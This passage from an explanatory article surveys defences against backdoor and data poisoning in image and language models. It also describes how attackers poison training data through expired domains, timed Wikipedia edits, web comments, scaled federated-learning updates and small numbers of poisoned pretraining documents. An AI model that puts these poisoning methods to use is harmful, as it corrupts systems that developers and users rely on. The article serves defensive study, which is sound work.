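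The guarantees are real, but they cover a very mild attack. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a pattern of size 0.1 changes each value by about half of one brightness level out of 255. The fine-tuning sets were also tiny, with 0.1% of CIFAR-10 amounting to 50 images. The main table does not give the number of poisoned images, but the formula limits it. If all 1,000 CIFAR-10 models agreed, the cautious estimate of pA would be about 0.993, and the guarantee could cover at most 24 poisoned images. If all 200 ImageNette models agreed, it could cover at most 13.

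Activation clustering, which offers no proven guarantee, did better than RAB on ImageNette and MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10. It discards training images whose activations inside the network form unusual groups. With it, the network gave correct answers on 45–54% of the same ImageNette images and 57–64% of the MNIST ones.

The guarantee also covers only the pattern, because it compares the model with one trained on the same images without the pattern but still with the attacker's labels. In the door lock example, the lock would give someone wearing the purple sunglasses the same answer as a lock trained on the same strangers without sunglasses, still labelled as the finance director. A few dozen mislabelled strangers would probably have little effect on the lock, but RAB doesn't prove that, and Weber and colleagues say an attacker could still do damage by changing labels alone.

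Another problem is that the defence requires training 1,000 models, which is practical when each needs only a little fine-tuning but not when each takes months. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an item by looking up the most similar training examples, Weber and colleagues found a way to calculate the vote exactly without training hundreds of models. This worked fairly well on a table of spam emails, with certified accuracy of 33–42%, but on images certified accuracy stayed below 2%.

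### Certificates for words and for finished models

RAB limits how much an attacker can alter each value, which makes little sense for text, where the attacker adds whole words. *TextGuard*, which Pei, Jia and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, limits the number of trigger words instead. It assigns every word in the vocabulary to one of several groups and splits each training text accordingly. It then trains one classifier per group, which receives only that group's words, and the classifiers vote. A one-word trigger can reach only one classifier, however many texts the attacker has poisoned. With seven groups, at least four classifiers receive no part of a three-word trigger.

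With 10% of the training texts poisoned and a one-word trigger, certified accuracy was 36% on film reviews, 60% on toxic comments and 75% on news topics. Two older methods, which divide the training set by example rather than by word, had zero certified accuracy on all three. Even at 1% poison, the toxic-comment data contains about 58 bad texts. The older methods would need at least 116 classifiers to outvote them, and each classifier would have too little data to learn much.

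Longer triggers quickly weaken the guarantee. In a test on toxic comments with seven groups, certified accuracy fell from 56% for one trigger word to 12% for three. More groups would help, but each classifier would receive less of every sentence. That loss is tolerable when sorting news by topic, but it would seriously impair question answering, where the meaning depends on how the words fit together.

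RAB and TextGuard both require the defender to control the training. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a detector for finished models, such as one a company has downloaded. The detector takes a clean image from each class, adds random noise many times, and records the model's outputs. In a backdoored model, the target class tends to turn up too often, because images that set off the backdoor lie close to ordinary ones. The defender also trains a few clean models of the same design on a small set of clean images. The detector raises an alarm if a class turns up unusually often compared with the results from these models.

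CBD's certificate guarantees an alarm if the trigger is small enough and still works on images with added noise. For triggers of size up to 0.75 with success rates above 90%, the detector caught 98–100% of backdoored models on three simpler datasets, and the guarantee covered 84–98%. On the harder TinyImageNet, it caught 72%, the guarantee covered 40%, and 10% of clean models set off false alarms. Xiang and colleagues hope that detectors and robust training will eventually cover every attack together, with each backdoor either strong enough to detect or weak enough to disable. Nobody has proved that every backdoor will be one or the other. CBD also does not cover models with several triggers or targets.

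### Erasing a backdoor, or never learning it

Neural Attention Distillation and Anti-Backdoor Learning have no certified guarantees, but they work against much larger triggers than certificates cover. Yige Li, then at Xidian University, is the first author of both.

In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) fine-tune a copy of a backdoored model on a small set of clean images, which weakens the backdoor, and use this copy as a teacher. To stop the original model from reacting to the trigger, they then train it to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in the image each part of the network responds most strongly. With 5% of the clean training data, this cut the average success rate of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 37.4%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Against the blending attack from 2017, the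 success rate fell from nearly 100% to 4.0%.

However, the team chose a different strength of distillation for each attack, and a real defender would not know which attack to prepare for. An overlapping team, which included Bo Li, retested the defence against ten attacks and got worse results. After distillation, the attacks succeeded 20.4% of the time on average, and one still succeeded 58.7% of the time.

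A more serious problem is that a backdoor can remain after its original trigger has largely stopped working, so a low success rate for that trigger is poor evidence that a model is clean. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the original triggers of four attacks worked only 8–10% of the time after Neural Attention Distillation, but alternative triggers worked 63–85% of the time. For the blending attack, the rates were 7.9% and 79.1%. Two 2024 studies, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* and *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, had also found that backdoors persist in models that seem clean after a defence, and that an attacker can reactivate them. The attack in *BadBone* (2026), which plants backdoors in general-purpose vision models that others then adapt, also remained effective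 after distillation.

The retest of distillation comes from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method meant to stop the model from acquiring the backdoor. Li, Koren and colleagues noticed that networks learn poisoned images much faster than clean ones, since linking a trigger to a label is easier than learning to recognise a horse. Their method exaggerates this difference. For the first 20 of 100 rounds of training, whenever the model's error on an image falls below a set level, the method adjusts the model to raise it. The error on clean images stays around that level, while the error on poisoned ones tends to fall below it. The method then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest error and spends the remaining rounds training the model to get those images wrong and the rest right.

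On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, the defence cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%, with slightly higher clean accuracy than ordinary training on the same data. It was less effective against the 2017 blending attack, which still succeeded 16–25% of the time across three datasets. Li and colleagues suspect that blended patterns resemble things that occur naturally in photographs.

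Those tests also used far more poison than the 2017 study, which makes it easier to fill the 1% with poisoned examples. With 57 poisoned photographs among 600,000, the method would set aside about 6,000 images, and at least 99% of them would be clean, so it would mostly unlearn good data.

### Do any certificates reach language models?

So far, certified guarantees against poisoning cover only small language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), who are at Imperial College London and not in Li's group, certified models with about 1 to 4 billion weights in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. The retest of BadChain used models with up to 70 billion weights.

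Ghitu and Wicker divide the fine-tuning data by example, train a separate copy of the model on each part, and take a vote among the copies' outputs. Changing one example, however drastically, can corrupt only one copy, so a large enough majority holds despite a known number of changes. In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion weights. For the typical request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool.

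That is a much more useful limit than RAB's, but it doesn't make the agent reliable. The fine-tuned agent chose the right tool only 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning. Answering a request on one graphics processor took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the copies in parallel would shorten this. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data, so poison in the original training data would reach every copy. Voting among 20 copies cut the success rate of a practical poisoning attack from as much as 49% to below 6%, but Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems that remain open.

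Larger models have to rely on defences without proofs. *BEEAR* (2024) uses the finding that different triggers shift a language model's internal representations in roughly the same direction. It searches for such a shift and trains the model to behave safely despite it, so the defender needs examples of unwanted behaviour but doesn't need to know the trigger. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) warns that many existing defences look for statistical oddities in a single reply, and that these may fade when an agent plans, retrieves records and uses tools over many steps.

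None of the training-time certificates applies to BadChain or AgentPoison, because those attacks do not alter the training data. Ghitu and Wicker describe separate research on certifying answers drawn from retrieved documents. The model answers from each document separately, and a program combines the results. The same idea might protect an agent's memory, but only if enough of the retrieved records are clean. In the AgentPoison tests, the agent retrieved only planted records 81% of the time, which would leave this defence no clean records to use.

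## What the attacks imply for training data and the AI supply chain

Every attack described so far assumes that someone can get the poison into the system. The attacker in the 2017 study was a hypothetical insider on the team that labels the photographs, but many AI systems are open to people with no inside access. In the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), Li and eight co-authors write that ordinary computer security tries to keep outsiders out, whereas people who build large datasets often invite them in by collecting material from anonymous sources on the web. Li has also had a commercial interest in the problem through Virtue AI.

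### Buying a piece of the web

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone training on one must download the pictures, perhaps years after the list came out. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later downloaders receive from it.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests to them. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only an error message.

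To see whether this much control would matter, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. Because the published list fixes the captions, they had to choose images whose captions already suited the attack. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. The attack used no trigger, so the experiment didn't test a backdoor.

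Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because dataset builders use its official snapshots, which capture each page as it is at that moment, including vandalism that an editor removes minutes later. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the snapshot would reach an article. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles, but acknowledged that editing limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below that.

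An attacker can also poison training data by leaving comments on web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues followed simulated comments through the steps that turn web pages into training text. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the comments on those pages survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 770 pages for each one that reached the training set. The researchers did not post on real sites, some of which would block automated comments, and they tested only one set of filters.

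### Data that nobody else can see

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. A group of hospitals might do this to protect patient records. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each one trains a copy on its own data and returns only the changes to the weights, and the server combines them:

new model = old model + (η / n) × (sum of the n participants' changes)

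Here η sets how far the server moves the model in each round. The server has no access to the data, so a malicious participant can train on anything.

Li co-wrote *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which presents a backdoor attack on this system. Four attackers each train on a different piece of a trigger, and the shared model learns to respond to the whole trigger. In one version, each attacker also multiplies its changes by 100. With η = 0.1 and n = 10, each participant's changes normally have a weight of 0.1 / 10 = 0.01, so this scaling gives an attacker's changes a weight of 1 and largely overrides everyone else's.

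Later rounds of training without an attack gradually weaken such a backdoor. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the split trigger still worked 89% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for a complete trigger planted by a single attacker. Xie and colleagues concluded that splitting the trigger makes the attack more persistent and harder to detect.

That comparison was unfair. Xie and colleagues gave both attacks about the same number of trigger pixels, but DBA had four attackers and the centralized attack had one. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) used 875 training runs to separate the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when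 both attacks were equally well tuned. Splitting helped when the pieces were in the corners of the image but not in DBA's more compact layout.

So the number of attackers probably explains much of the gap between 89% and 21%. This makes it important for an operator to stop one person from registering many fake participants. Screening the participants' changes is harder because some systems encrypt them for privacy, and Goldblum and colleagues point out that the server then cannot check the changes for tampering.

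### Downloaded models

Many organisations download a trained model and adapt it, so they can inherit any backdoor its maker put in. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a backdoored model on American traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new model classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, slightly more than a model without the backdoor, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. Strengthening the backdoor reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

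The backdoor survived in a weaker form, causing errors rather than reliably producing a target output. The user had also left the early layers unchanged. According to Goldblum and colleagues, retraining the whole network nearly eliminated basic backdoors of this kind.

Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of downloadable models. Anyone could edit its list of links. Many entries included a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does, but 22 had none. One popular model did not match its published hash, and nobody mentioned this in the 24 comments on its page. The model's author had probably forgotten to update the hash, but an attacker's replacement might have gone unnoticed too.

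### Is 250 documents enough for a language model?

The 2017 backdoor needed only a few dozen photographs. Language models learn from far more data. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining (the initial training on a huge body of text) assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed number of poisoned documents instead. The team, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. As is usual, larger models received proportionally more text, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text.

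The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this fairly harmless behaviour because it is easy to measure in a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. They measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. One hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

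Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

### Counts and percentages

Suppose a developer increases its training set from 260 billion tokens to 2.6 trillion. If an attacker must poison 0.1% of the text, the number of documents required rises from about 155,000 to 1.5 million, assuming they are as long as those in the study. The larger dataset then offers some protection. But if 250 documents are always enough, the larger dataset is easier to poison, because the developer collects text from more places while the attacker needs no more documents than before.

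The count probably stays constant because clean text almost never contains the trigger, though the study did not isolate this cause. Adding more clean text therefore gives the model little that contradicts the poison, just as adding photographs of other employees would do little to dilute the false ones of the finance director.

The count does not apply in every case, though. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean examples can strengthen the backdoor, depending on what the clean examples are. A small Gemma model learned to respond to a trigger by answering in German when the clean data included number sequences, but not when it was all general instructions.

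The number of poisoned documents also doesn't measure how much poison each one contains. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker could get 250 poisoned pages into a training set by trying to comment on between 100,000 and a million pages. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish study averaged 1,680 tokens. The 250 comments would contain less than a twentieth as much text, and nobody has shown that this would be enough to poison a model.

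### Harder behaviours and later training

Producing gibberish is also much simpler than most behaviors an attacker would want. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

The closest test so far supports that caution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor made the largest agent run the attacker's program on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that might appear in the user's own request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string the attacker had to insert. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts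 worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish study, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. A more complex behaviour may therefore need many more poisoned documents. But Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their percentage of the training data.

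Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into a usable assistant. Other results on survival conflict:

- In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor survived clean training and grew stronger with model size. The success rate with the ordinary trigger was 13.1% in the smallest agent, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.
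- Graf and colleagues found the opposite pattern for poison that promoted one company over a rival. It shifted the largest model's preferences by 19.0 percentage points before fine-tuning and only 2.6 afterwards, and the larger models generally retained less of the effect.
- The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes an earlier study in which three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after further training.
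- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

One possible partial explanation is that the company preference had no trigger, so ordinary training could correct it directly, while a backdoor has no effect unless its trigger appears. The explanation is only partial because the backdoor that preference training deactivated did have a trigger. For now, a developer can't rely on later training to fix a poisoned model.

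### Has anyone done this?

Confirmed attacks are scarce. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains whose owners and images had both changed. They found no attack, and the one suspicious domain belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. Goldblum and colleagues cite the manipulation of the chatbot Tay and of commercial spam filters, but in those cases outsiders fed a system bad data and did not plant hidden triggers.

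Laboratory attackers also have advantages that real ones may lack. Souly et al. and Hu et al. put the poison directly into the training set. In the version of DBA that poisons repeatedly, the server selects every attacker in every round, but a real server might choose participants at random. Goldblum et al. note that many poisoning attacks without triggers are less effective than claimed when the victim uses different training settings.

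These are good reasons to doubt that backdoors are already common. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence, because a successful backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged and few people have looked for one.

### Which safeguards stop which attacks?

| Safeguard | Helps against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each file's hash | Images or models that someone swaps after publication | Poison already in the file when its publisher computed the hash |
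| Delaying Wikipedia snapshots | Bad edits that moderators soon reverse | Edits that moderators don't notice |
| Digital signatures | Impostors and altered files | A dishonest or compromised publisher |
| Provenance records of who supplied each item | Anonymous sources, and poison that a developer needs to trace and remove | An insider whom the developer trusts |
| Screening the data | Gibberish and obvious false labels | Correctly labelled poison and plausible prose |
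| Checking an agent's actions before they run | Dangerous commands, whatever caused them | Wrong answers that involve no unusual action |

Hashes are easy to publish, but enforcing them can shrink a dataset considerably. Six datasets began to include hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. However, websites often resize or recompress pictures, which changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

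Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day rather than five minutes before finalising a Wikipedia snapshot would let moderators catch 90% of vandalism instead of 50%. An attacker could respond by choosing articles that few people watch.

Screening works best on the poison that looks strangest. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of false claims. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was also ordinary prose, which stated the backdoor's rule as fact. They recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, since the developer can't be sure the training data is clean.

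Checks on training data also miss BadChain and AgentPoison. An operator could keep provenance records for an agent's memory too, but in the MINJA attack the agent writes the bad entries itself, so the operator would have to record which user's request led to each entry, not just which program saved it.
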